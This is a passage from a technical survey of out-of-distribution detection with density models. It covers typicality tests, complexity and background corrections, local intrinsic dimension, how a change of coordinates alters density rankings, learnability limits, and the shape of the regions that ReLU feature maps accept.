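where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The squares of a training sample's coordinates average 1, so ‖x‖² averages 3,072 and the last term averages −1,536. Now suppose that OOD inputs come from a Gaussian with the same centre and half the standard deviation. Their squared coordinates average 1/4, so the last term averages −384. The OOD inputs therefore receive on average 1,152 nats more log-density than training samples. Among training samples the log-density has a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so the two groups do not overlap and a one-sided threshold accepts the OOD inputs.

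If the threshold accepts 95% of training samples, the accepted region is a ball of radius 56.6. The training samples lie close to its surface, about √3072 = 55.4 from the origin, while the OOD inputs lie deep inside, at about 27.7.

The typical set excludes the region around the Gaussian's mean. The entropy H of a distribution is the average of −log p(x) over its own samples, and the typical set contains the points for which −log p(x) is within a chosen distance ε of H. For the Gaussian, this is the shell |‖x‖² − 3072| ≤ 2ε. A shell from radius 54.0 to radius 56.8 holds 95% of the samples, with 2.5% inside it and 2.5% beyond it.

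This change removes almost no volume. The hollow interior makes up less than one part in 10^66 of the ball that encloses it, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. The shell has over 100,000 times the volume of the 95% ball because its outer radius is slightly larger. The ball would therefore still be the better choice if OOD inputs were spread evenly over space, as Bishop assumed, but the shell is better for OOD inputs that collect in the interior.

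### Testing for typicality

Nobody can write down the typical set of a neural density model, so Nalisnick and colleagues test for membership using the model's log-densities. For a batch of M inputs, their rule is to accept if

| −(1/M) Σ log p̂(x_m) − Ĥ | ≤ ε,

where Ĥ is the average of −log p̂ over the training set. They set ε by drawing many batches of size M from held-out normal data and taking the 99% quantile of the left-hand side. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten, while flagging about 1% of batches of new photographs.

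In the Gaussian example, the groups are so far apart that one input would be enough to distinguish them. Photographs vary much more in log-density, and their values overlap with those of house numbers. Even a rule that rejected high densities instead of low ones would have an AUROC of only 0.925, based on Choi and colleagues' figures. Averaging over a batch reduces the spread, but Morningstar and colleagues object that a deployed system usually has to decide about one input at a time. Batch testing also makes the accepted region a set of batches instead of a set of single inputs, so the same image can pass in one batch and fail in another. A batch can even pass because one image's overly high density offsets another's overly low density.

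The test fails when OOD inputs have log-densities similar to those of the training data. It flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 OOD images from CIFAR-100. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the log-densities of CIFAR images peaked at almost the same value as those of faces, and no cut-off could separate them reliably.

With a flow, a developer can instead test whether the noise vector z = g(x) looks like a Gaussian sample, as it should if x is normal. Choi and colleagues measured how far z was from the shell of radius 55.4. This raised the AUROC on house numbers to 0.744, but the AUROC was 0.229 on CelebA and 0.123 on small ImageNet pictures, both far below chance. In Nalisnick and colleagues' batch experiments, a similar rule flagged only 35% of batches of 25 house numbers.

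One reason is that the flow had not turned photographs into Gaussian noise. The radius of a true Gaussian sample has a standard deviation of 0.7, so nearly all samples would lie between 54 and 57. Choi and colleagues found average radii between 42 and 54 for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA. This test accepts the images that the flow maps into the shell, so if the shell is in the wrong place, the test accepts the wrong set of images.

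A single image gives 3,072 noise values, so a stricter goodness-of-fit test can compare their distribution with a bell curve. This test would reject the vector (55.4, 0, …, 0), which has the right length but only one non-zero coordinate. The accepted region then shrinks to the parts of the shell where the coordinates have a roughly Gaussian distribution. But the test ignores the order of the coordinates, so a Gaussian sample that passes would still pass after being sorted from smallest to largest, even though a random draw is extremely unlikely to come out in that order.

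Morningstar and colleagues generalise typicality to several measurements at once, in a method they call density of states estimation. They compute statistics T₁, …, T_D of each training input, such as the log-density or its separate components, and fit a one-dimensional kernel density q̂_j to the values of each. The score is

S(x) = Σ log q̂_j(T_j(x)), summed over j = 1, …, D,

and a low score means that the measurements are rare among normal inputs. It works on single inputs and needs no OOD examples. In the Gaussian case, the log-density alone would give the shell. Adding the largest coordinate as a second statistic would cut away (55.4, 0, …, 0), since the largest of 3,072 Gaussian values is almost always between 3 and 5.

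Morningstar and colleagues report better detection than other methods that use neither labels nor OOD examples, on pairs of image datasets where earlier detectors had failed. However, their score is a sum that treats the statistics as independent, and an OOD input passes if it looks ordinary on all of them. They derived a bound to help choose the statistics, but its values were indistinguishable for several candidates, so they used many together.

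Choi and colleagues doubted that typicality causes the failure, because a score that does not correct for typicality appeared to fix it. They trained five models and scored each input by the average of its log-densities minus their variance, which penalises inputs on which the models disagree. In a Gaussian example this score, called WAIC, is still highest at the origin, so it does not correct for typicality. Yet it raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.075 to 1.000. If that result held in general, disagreement between models would be a better explanation than the shape of the typical set. But Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce it in 2019, and when Ren and colleagues tried WAIC on MNIST digits with a model trained on clothing, the AUROC was 0.221. These later results weaken the case against typicality.

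### Variance, complexity and entropy

The half-width Gaussian is close to an account that Nalisnick and colleagues had already given in 2018. They restricted Glow so that the determinant term was the same for every image, and approximated the log-density by a quadratic function around the mean image, which is roughly the same for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The average log-density of house numbers then exceeds that of photographs by about

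(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²).

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the pixel variance of photographs minus that of house numbers in each colour channel, summed over the image. The α's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the noise distribution. Every term is a square times a positive number, so the result cannot be negative, whatever the weights. House numbers have about the same mean as photographs and less variance, so they lie inside the region that photographs occupy.

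The approximation is crude but testable. Moving all pixel values towards mid-grey reduces their variance, so it should raise the density, and it did for both collections.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, attribute the effect to simplicity more generally. They took images of random noise, averaged the pixels in blocks of increasing size and stretched the results back to full size. The log-density rose with each increase in block size and was highest for images of a single colour. This experiment does not separate simplicity from variance, because averaging noise also reduces its variance. For more direct evidence, they compressed images from a dozen collections without loss, as a PNG file does, and compared the compressed sizes with the log-densities from models trained on CIFAR-10. Images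 that compressed to smaller files tended to have higher log-densities, with a correlation stronger than −0.9, so a detector that used file size instead of the neural network would have ranked the images almost identically.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain why this should happen. If OOD inputs have distribution Q, their average log-density under the model is

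E_Q[log p̂(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ p̂) − H(Q).

The divergence KL(Q ‖ p̂) measures how badly the model fits the OOD inputs, which is what a detector needs. But the average log-likelihood also depends on the entropy H(Q), which is low for simple, predictable inputs and so raises their average. In the Gaussian example, the OOD inputs lose 977 nats because of the divergence and gain 2,129 nats because their entropy is lower, which leaves the net gain of 1,152 nats calculated above. The model in that example matches the training distribution exactly, so a better fit would not have helped.

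An average can be high because of a few extreme inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to rule this out. If the log-density of an OOD input minus that of a normal input has mean μ > 0 and variance σ², the OOD input has the higher density with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the Gaussian example, μ = 1,152 and σ² = 1,632, so the probability is at least 99.8%.

### Correcting for complexity or background

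If entropy is what distorts the score, a detector can try to subtract it. Serrà and colleagues estimate the complexity of a single input by its compressed size L(x) and compute

S(x) = −log₂ p̂(x) − L(x),

with both terms in bits per dimension. They treat an input as OOD if S is high, which means that a general-purpose compressor describes it more briefly than the model trained on normal data does.

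The effect on the accepted region is easy to work out for the Gaussian. Suppose that the compressor measures the average squared coordinate of the input, v = ‖x‖²/3072, and uses the best code for a Gaussian of that variance. Ignoring the few bits needed to record v, the total difference in nats is

1536 · (v − 1 − log v).

This score is zero at v = 1 and positive everywhere else, so a detector that accepts only small scores accepts inputs in a shell around radius 55.4. The half-width inputs have v = 1/4 and a score of 977 nats, equal to the divergence. The score grows without limit towards the origin, so the detector now rejects the origin, where the density is highest, more strongly than any other point.

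On real images, the correction works well for simple OOD inputs and much less well for others. The table gives AUROC values for models trained on CIFAR-10, with the log-density alone and with the correction. PixelCNN++ is an autoregressive model.

| Compared with CIFAR-10 training images | Glow, density | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, density | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
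| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The last row should be 0.5 because its images are normal. Glow scores 0.618 there, so some of its apparent success on CIFAR-100 comes from distinguishing training images from new ones. With PixelCNN++, the corrected score barely separates CIFAR-100 from the training images. The two CIFAR collections contain photographs of similar complexity, so subtracting complexity does little to change their order.

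Ren and colleagues use a second neural network in place of the compressor. They regard each input as a mixture of background, such as the black area around a digit, and meaningful content. In Fashion-MNIST and MNIST images, the log-density closely followed the share of black pixels, with a correlation of 0.85. To build a model of the background alone, they replace a random share of the values in each training input, usually 10–20%, which destroys the content but preserves the overall statistics. They train a second model p̂₀ on the damaged inputs and score

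LLR(x) = log p̂(x) − log p̂₀(x).

If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels. The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits, from 0.095 to about 0.93 for photographs against house numbers, and from 0.626 to 0.755 for bacteria. The bacterial result was the best among the methods Ren and colleagues compared, but the unknown bacterium still scores higher than the known one in about a quarter of pairs. The method also requires choosing how much to damage the inputs. Ren and colleagues chose this amount using OOD collections other than the test collection, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, though they show that simulated OOD inputs can be used instead.

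Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the entropy H(Q) cancels in the average of any such ratio, which becomes KL(Q ‖ p̂₀) − KL(Q ‖ p̂). But the divergence from the background model takes its place, and that can be just as harmful. Suppose that in the Gaussian example the background model is a Gaussian with twice the standard deviation of the training data. The log-ratio is then

2129 − (3/8) · ‖x‖²,

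which again is highest at the origin. The accepted region is exactly the same ball as before, and the half-width inputs still score higher than training samples, 1,841 compared with 977. A compressor avoids this because it adapts its code to each input. A fixed background model helps only if it gives the simple OOD inputs a high density as well.

Entropy alone cannot explain why models of real images accept unfamiliar inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that if no image could belong to both collections, a perfect model of photographs would give house numbers a density of zero, so their average log-density would be minus infinity however low their entropy. Actual models give them high densities, so poor fit is probably part of the cause.

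### Thin, dense regions

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) describes how a model can fit its training data well and still be badly wrong about simple images. Its example is a mixture of two distant Gaussians in three dimensions. The main Gaussian, which represents normal data, is wide in two directions, with standard deviation σ, and thin in the third, with standard deviation ε. The second has a tiny weight δ and is wide in one direction and thin in two. The density is higher at the centre of the second Gaussian than at the centre of the main one whenever ε is less than about σδ.

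With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸, the stray component produces one sample in a million, yet its peak density is 100 times that of the normal component. Training does little to prevent this, because moving a millionth of the probability to the stray component lowers the average log-density of the training data by only about a millionth of a nat. In the 3,072 dimensions of an image, the stray component can be much wider, since halving its width in each of 100 directions multiplies its density by 2^100.

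This explains why models give high density to images simpler than their training data but not to more varied ones. Simple images vary in fewer ways than photographs, so they can occupy a region that is thin in many directions, where the density is high but the probability is negligible. If a model gave high density to a collection that varied in more ways than its training data, the region's large volume would give it a large probability, and the model would generate such images. This argument does not explain why a model of photographs should place one of these thin regions on house numbers in particular. Kamkari and colleagues explain that using earlier work, which found that flows respond mainly to local detail and to correlations between neighbouring pixels, both of which house numbers share with photographs.

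Their repair uses the local intrinsic dimension, LID(x), which is the number of directions in which one can move away from x without leaving the dense region. In the example it is 2 at the normal centre and 1 at the stray one. The detector accepts an input only if

log p̂(x) ≥ t and LID(x) ≥ m,

for two cut-offs t and m. This removes the thin sheets and threads from the accepted region and leaves the rest of the level set as it was.

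For a diffusion model, one way to estimate the dimension is to add a little noise to x many times and compute the gradient of the model's log-density at each noisy copy. Near a thin sheet, the gradients point back towards it, so they span only the directions perpendicular to the sheet. Subtracting the number of these directions from 3,072 gives LID(x). The method needs only one trained model and no OOD examples, and Kamkari and colleagues report that it matches or exceeds the best earlier results with the same kinds of model.

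The dimension check does not help with the half-width Gaussian, because the density there is smooth in all 3,072 directions at every point, including the origin. LID(x) is therefore 3,072 everywhere, and the accepted region remains a ball. The typicality test easily rejects those inputs but can miss a thin region whose density is ordinary. The dimension check can also reject normal images that are unusually plain, such as a distant aeroplane against a clear sky.

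## Would a perfect density model settle which inputs are normal?

Density models accept unfamiliar inputs partly because they fit the data badly, but Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even the exact density of the normal data would not settle which inputs are normal. An invertible change of coordinates loses no information about an input, but it changes the density at each point and can change which points are densest. Whether an input has high density therefore depends on the coordinates as well as the data.

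### The same readings in different coordinates

Suppose that normal sensor readings x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The probability of a reading above c is 1 − c², so the densest half of the probability lies above x = 0.707. Now suppose that the software records v = x⁴ instead. Anyone can recover x by taking the fourth root. The probability of a recorded value below v is x² = √v, and differentiating gives the density

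p(v) = 1/(2√v),

which falls as v rises. The densest half is now v < 0.25, or x < 0.707. A detector that accepts the densest half of normal readings therefore accepts exactly the readings that it would have rejected before.

| Reading | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 5.6 |
| x = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

If the software records x², all readings have the same density, and a threshold accepts either all of them or none.

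The level set is the smallest set that holds a given share of the probability, and a set's size depends on the coordinates. The readings above 0.707, which hold half the probability, take up 29% of the range of x but 75% of the range of v. If abnormal readings were spread evenly over x, accepting the upper half would let through 29% of them, and accepting the lower half would let through 71%. If they were spread evenly over v, the figures would be 75% and 25%. Bishop's assumption that abnormal inputs are uniform therefore means something different in each coordinate system.

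A linear change of coordinates preserves the ranking of inputs by density because it multiplies every density by the same factor, as Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) point out in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*. The common practice of subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation is one such change.

Nonlinear changes of coordinates can alter the density ranking in almost any way. To make a density uniform in several dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh replace the first coordinate with its cumulative probability (the share of normal inputs with a smaller value), the second with its cumulative probability given the first, and so on. If the density is positive throughout a convex region, this spreads the data evenly over a unit cube. The log-density is 0 everywhere in the cube, so the typicality test accepts every point in it too.

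They can also give the inputs any continuous set of scores s(x) that stays above some positive number. They leave every coordinate except the last unchanged and replace the last one, x_D, with

∫ p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt, integrated from 0 to x_D.

This stretches volume near x by a factor of p(x)/s(x), so the new density is p(x) divided by that factor, which is s(x). In the sensor example, s(x) = 1/(2x²) gives the integral of 4t³, which is x⁴. Someone who wanted to defeat a detector could set s to 0.1 inside a ball of normal inputs and to 1 everywhere else. The detector would then reject the ball and accept everything outside it, including all OOD inputs.

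Fixing the distribution in the new coordinates does not solve the problem. A normalising flow, for example, learns to turn normal inputs into standard Gaussian noise. But Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, for any two inputs, some continuous invertible map swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. They first spread the data evenly over a cube and place the two inputs on opposite sides of the centre of a ball inside it. They then rotate the inside of the ball by an angle that is 180° at the inputs and falls to zero at the surface. The rotation preserves volume, so the data stay uniform, and reversing the first step restores the original distribution. Two flows could therefore both produce perfect Gaussian noise but rank two inputs differently by distance from its centre. The results of a detector that tests the noise vector thus depend on which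 flow training produced.

### How much does this matter in practice?

Kasieczka and colleagues tested the effect on the kinds of detectors physicists use to search for new particles. The normal data came from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, and the abnormal data from the same Gaussian shifted by 1 in each coordinate. A normalising flow and an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) both identified the abnormal data reasonably well in the original coordinates, but failed when the researchers replaced each coordinate with its cumulative probability.

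The detectors did worse than chance when the new coordinate was tanh(x + 2). This function squeezes large values of x together just below 1, which raises their density. The density of normal data is then highest near x = 2, so the detectors scored inputs on the abnormal side as especially normal.

These transformations are contrived, as Kasieczka and colleagues acknowledge. They found a smaller but still noticeable effect on simulated particle collisions described by realistic measurements. Le Lan and Dinh also concede that developers rarely distort their inputs to mislead a detector, but they argue that ordinary image formats already contain arbitrary choices, such as how a camera sensor responds to light and how software shrinks an image.

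They also construct a failure in ordinary red, green and blue pixel values. Nearly all pixels in their example are close to black and spread over a cube of side 10. About one in 1,000 is white and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, with each of these two colours spread over a cube of side 1. The black cube has 1,000 times the volume of the white one, so black and white pixels both have a density of about 0.001, while grey pixels have a density of 0.0001. A perfect density model would reject only the grey pixels, though most people would pick out the white ones as unusual. This result is partly reasonable, since white pixels are ten times as common as grey ones. But people also notice how far white is from the other colours, and the density of white pixels doesn't measure that distance.

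### What could fix the coordinates?

Le Lan and Dinh base their objection on the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's decision about an input should not change under any continuous invertible change of coordinates. Classification already works this way, because a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when saved in another format.

A developer with a reason to prefer certain coordinates can reject this principle. For example, an engineer might know that faults are about equally likely to push a pressure reading to any value in a range. That would justify using the density of pressure instead of the density of its logarithm. But the justification is a belief about abnormal readings, and normal readings cannot confirm it.

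Using probabilities instead of densities, as one can for digital images, does not fully solve the problem. Relabelling the possible images leaves their probabilities unchanged, but thresholding a probability is equivalent to comparing it with a uniform distribution over all possible images, nearly all of which look like static. This rule is optimal for detecting static, but developers are rarely worried about static. Le Lan and Dinh add that probabilities still depend on how finely one divides up the inputs, such as how software splits words into units.

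Another reply is to score inputs by the ratio of the normal density p to a reference density q, as the likelihood-ratio detectors for images and bacterial DNA do. For an invertible change of coordinates z = f(x) with Jacobian J(x), the change-of-variables formula gives

p_Z(z) / q_Z(z) = [p_X(x) / |det J(x)|] / [q_X(x) / |det J(x)|] = p_X(x) / q_X(x).

The Jacobian factors cancel in the ratio. In the sensor example, with the uniform distribution over x as the reference, the ratio is 2x. After the change to v = x⁴, the reference density becomes 1/(4v^(3/4)) and the ratio becomes 2v^(1/4), which equals 2x.

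The developer still has to choose the reference q. If q is uniform over v, the ratio is 1/(2x²), which ranks the readings in the opposite order. Le Lan and Dinh describe the reference as an explicit guess about the distribution of anomalies.

Kasieczka and colleagues avoided guessing by training a classifier to distinguish normal data from a mixture that contained 10% abnormal data. The classifier estimates the ratio of the two densities, and it performed equally well in all three coordinate systems. But this method requires data containing the right kind of abnormal input, which developers of OOD detectors usually lack. Kasieczka and colleagues also caution that only the true ratio is exactly independent of the coordinates. A network that estimates the ratio may still learn more easily in some coordinates than in others.

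Many developers instead rely on the features of a trained network. Le Lan and Dinh argue that this doesn't solve the problem, even if the features contain only relevant information and each one corresponds to a meaningful property. Stretching each feature separately could still change the density ranking. Anyone using a feature-based detector therefore assumes that training for another task happened to place unfamiliar inputs where normal features are sparse. The large differences between encoders on the same OOD collection suggest that whether this assumption holds depends on the network and the kind of OOD input.

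The choice of coordinates would not matter if OOD inputs occurred only where the density of normal inputs was exactly zero, because a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse cannot make a zero density positive. A perfect model could then accept every input with positive density and reject the rest without error. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real datasets separate so cleanly, because adding even slight Gaussian noise to photographs makes their density positive everywhere.

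### Learning from normal examples alone

In practice, a developer has a finite sample of normal inputs instead of a perfect density. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study what an algorithm can learn from such a sample. Suppose that a share α of the inputs in use are OOD. If there is only one normal class, the error rate, or risk, of an acceptance rule h is

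R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h),

where R_in is the false-rejection rate and R_out the false-acceptance rate. Fang and colleagues call a pair of normal and OOD distributions a domain. Detection is learnable for a collection of domains if one algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule as its sample grows, at a rate that holds for every domain in the collection.

The algorithm sees no OOD inputs, so it doesn't know α and needs a rule that is nearly the best for every α. This gives a necessary condition for learnability:

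lowest R_α = (1 − α) · (lowest R_in) + α · (lowest R_out).

It means that rules must exist that come arbitrarily close to the lowest false-rejection rate and the lowest false-acceptance rate at the same time.

The condition fails when the distributions overlap. In the sensor example, suppose half the readings are OOD and uniform over x. The best rule accepts readings above 0.5. It rejects 25% of normal readings and accepts 50% of OOD ones, so its risk is 0.375. But the right-hand side of the condition is zero, because accepting everything avoids all false rejections and rejecting everything avoids all false acceptances. Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm with at least two ways of dividing inputs into accepted and rejected can learn detection across all domains.

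They prove a similar theorem for AUROC, which does not depend on α. Here the best ranking depends on the OOD distribution. If OOD readings are uniform over x, the best ranking favours large x and has an AUROC of 2/3. If they are uniform over v, the same ranking has an AUROC of 1/3, and the best one favours small x. The normal readings are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which ranking to use.

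Ruling out overlap does not guarantee that detection is learnable. For fully connected ReLU networks, Fang and colleagues show that some network size makes detection learnable across all non-overlapping domains if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. CIFAR-10 images meet this condition, since there are about 10^7398 possible images. An algorithm could accept exactly the images it had seen, and its false-rejection rate would approach zero as it saw more examples. But the general bound on that rate becomes useful only when there are more examples than possible images.

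Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen this result by allowing any acceptance rule. Suppose normal inputs appear uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. They might really be uniform everywhere except in a tiny gap, with every OOD input at a single point inside the gap. If the gap is small enough, a finite sample almost never reveals it. An algorithm that accepts a share a of the interval then has an expected risk of at least about αa if there is a gap in the worst place, and at least (1 − α)(1 − a) if there is none. Both bounds equal α(1 − α) when a = 1 − α, and any other a raises one of them, so no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α).

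With 10% OOD inputs, this limit is 0.09. Accepting every input has a risk of 0.10, so in the worst case the best detector can be only slightly better than none. The example also disproves a conjecture by Fang and others that detection is learnable if the acceptance rules are simple enough for ordinary supervised learning and include a good rule for every domain. The rules needed here are very simple because each accepts the whole interval except for one point.

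### What a learner has to assume

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Under uniform learnability, a developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough for a chosen accuracy, whichever domain in the collection is the true one. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm still stops and reaches that accuracy with high probability, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown normal distribution and has no upper bound across the collection. This weaker guarantee is possible under several assumptions where the stronger one is not.

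| Assumption | Non-uniform guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| OOD inputs more than a known distance τ from normal ones | Possible | Possible if normal inputs lie within a region of known diameter |
| No overlap, and either density changes gradually, with known limits | Possible | Possible if normal inputs lie within a region of known diameter |
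| No overlap, and normal inputs fill a convex region | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and normal inputs have a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions, even with a known diameter |

If there is a gap of more than τ, the algorithm accepts everything within τ of a training example. It can never accept an OOD input, however few examples it has, though a shortage of examples makes it reject normal inputs. To bound these rejections, Garov and Chaudhuri cover the normal region with cubes of diagonal τ. One example in a cube is enough for the algorithm to accept the whole cube. In n dimensions, with the normal inputs in a region of diameter R, fewer than

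M = (2√n · R/τ)^n

cubes are enough, and the number of examples required grows slightly faster than M. If R is ten times τ, M is about 10^18 in 10 dimensions and about 10^9353 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. This is an upper bound, and data concentrated near a low-dimensional surface would need far fewer examples. Fang and colleagues note that the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues is also consistent when there is such a gap and the input space is closed and bounded. The distance τ depends on the coordinates, though, so a gap between features need not correspond to a gap of similar size between images.

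The gradual-change assumption is Hölder continuity, which limits the difference in density between two points x and y to C · |x − y|^γ for known constants C and γ. If the OOD density is Hölder continuous and is zero at every normal input, little OOD probability can lie close to a training example, so the algorithm can accept small cubes that contain examples. If the normal density is Hölder continuous, it must be low near any OOD input, so the algorithm can accept cubes that contain enough examples. This second rule is a density threshold, and the continuity assumption gives it a guarantee. The density 2x does not satisfy the assumption because it drops from 2 to 0 at x = 1, so OOD readings could lie immediately above 1, next to the densest normal ones.

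If the normal region is convex, the algorithm can safely accept every point that lies between training examples. However, it can still reject most new normal inputs if nearly all of them lie exactly on a circle, because the polygon formed by a finite sample touches the circle only at the sampled points. Inputs that have a density cannot concentrate on the boundary like this, but they can lie so close to it that no single sample size is enough for every distribution. Convexity is also implausible for photographs in pixel coordinates, because the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure.

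In plain words, a developer has to assume that OOD inputs keep their distance from normal ones, that they are spread out enough not to hide in small gaps, or that normal inputs have a known shape or thin out before OOD inputs begin. The normal sample cannot confirm what these assumptions require of OOD inputs. (Other guarantees restrict the functions being learned and allow any OOD distribution.)

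The impossibility results concern the worst domain in a collection, so detectors can still do well on benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that benchmarks may have favourable properties, such as a clear separation between normal and OOD inputs, and that an average-case theory might explain more of the practical success. Fang and colleagues consider it an open question whether near-OOD inputs can be detected, because they may overlap with normal ones. Where the distributions overlap, Garov and Chaudhuri see little sense in trying to predict which one an input came from. A deterministic classifier gives identical inputs the same output regardless of their origin.

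## What shape does the accepted region have when the density is computed through a network?

Garov and Chaudhuri's guarantees concern accepted regions built from simple pieces, such as small cubes around training examples. Detectors that work on features also accept simple pieces, such as the Mahalanobis detector's one ellipsoid per class. But these ellipsoids lie in feature space, and a claim about the network's behaviour has to cover the inputs that the network maps into them.

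The accepted region A is the preimage of the ellipsoids under the feature map, which is the set of all inputs whose features lie in the ellipsoids. Researchers usually consider only inputs in a bounded box C, such as images whose pixel values lie in the allowed range. *PREMAP* (2024) defines the restricted preimage of a set O under a network f as {x ∈ C : f(x) ∈ O}.

### One piece for each activation pattern

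A ReLU unit is on if its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which units are on. Among inputs that share a pattern, each ReLU simply multiplies by 1 or 0, so a feature map with two layers has the form

h(x) = D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂).

Here W₁ and W₂ contain the weights, b₁ and b₂ contain the constants, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Multiplying out gives h(x) = W_S x + b_S for the pattern S, with W_S = D₂W₂D₁W₁. Each further layer adds its own weight matrix and diagonal matrix to this product. Convolutional layers fit the same form because they also compute weighted sums.

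The inputs with pattern S form a region R_S. A hyperplane separates the inputs for which a first-layer unit is on from those for which it is off. For a given D₁, the second-layer sums are also linear in x, so each second-layer unit adds another hyperplane. R_S is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, which makes it a convex polytope, possibly unbounded.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call R_S an activation region and distinguish it from a linear region, on which the network computes one fixed affine function. Several neighbouring activation regions can form a single linear region, for instance where a whole layer is off and the output is constant. A linear region need not be convex. For most choices of weights, though, the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are very similar.

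A Mahalanobis detector with class means μ_c, covariance Σ̂ and squared cut-off r² then accepts

A = ⋃_S ⋃_c {x ∈ R_S : (W_S x + b_S − μ_c)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (W_S x + b_S − μ_c) ≤ r²}.

For each activation pattern S and class, the inequality defines the preimage in input space of an ellipsoid in feature space. The accepted piece is the part of this preimage inside R_S, the region where no unit switches on or off. Both sets are convex, so their intersection is convex. The number of separate parts of A is therefore at most the number of activation regions times the number of classes. It can be much lower, because many regions contain no accepted inputs and pieces in neighbouring regions can join.

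A pulled-back ellipsoid is often unbounded. If moving x in a direction v leaves the features unchanged (W_S v = 0), the pulled-back set extends indefinitely in that direction, like a cylinder. A map from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features has at least 2,560 such independent directions in every activation region. Moving an accepted image in any of them leaves its score unchanged until a unit switches or a pixel reaches the limit of its range.

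The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues has a similar description, with cones in place of ellipsoids. It scales features to length 1, and a scaled vector lies within λ of a training vector v exactly when

h(x) · v ≥ (1 − λ²/2) · ‖h(x)‖.

For λ² < 2, this defines a convex cone around v. The detector accepts x if h(x) lies in at least k of these cones, so the accepted set of features is a union of intersections of k cones. With k = 50 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, there are about 10^170 ways to choose 50 cones, although most choices intersect only at the origin. If a kernel estimate or a diffusion model gives the density on the features, the level set of that density replaces the ellipsoid, and the pieces need not be convex.

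### A half-disc and an endless strip

A network with two inputs and two units is enough to show how far A can extend. Suppose the features are (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)) and the detector accepts features within 0.5 of the point (1, 0). The two units have four activation patterns.

| First unit | Second unit | Features | Accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | (x₁, x₂) | Upper half of the disc of radius 0.5 around (1, 0) |
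| On | Off | (x₁, 0) | Strip with 0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1.5 and x₂ ≤ 0 |
| Off | On | (0, x₂) | None |
| Off | Off | (0, 0) | None |

The accepted region is a half-disc on top of a strip that extends downwards forever. The input (1, −1,000,000) has features (1, 0), the centre of the accepted disc, so it gets the highest possible score. If all the training inputs had x₂ between −1 and 1, a reasonable density over the raw inputs would reject this point.

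A stricter threshold makes the strip narrower but no shorter. Reducing the radius from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the width from 1 to 0.2, and (1, −1,000,000) is among the last points to be rejected as the radius shrinks. The region stays unbounded unless the designer limits the inputs to a box or adds a score that falls with distance from the data. Many measurements, unlike pixel values, have no natural limits to use for the box.

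### Folding one interval into thousands

The accepted region can also consist of many separate parts. Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If a detector uses |x| as its only feature and accepts feature values within 0.25 of 1, it accepts inputs from 0.75 to 1.25 and from −1.25 to −0.75, even if every training input was positive.

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, describe this as folding space. Taking the absolute value folds the number line at zero, so x and −x land on the same point and the rest of the network treats them identically. In two dimensions, taking the absolute value of each coordinate folds all four quadrants onto one. Each further layer can fold the result again.

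To repeat the fold on a line, let

F(x) = 2|x| − 1.

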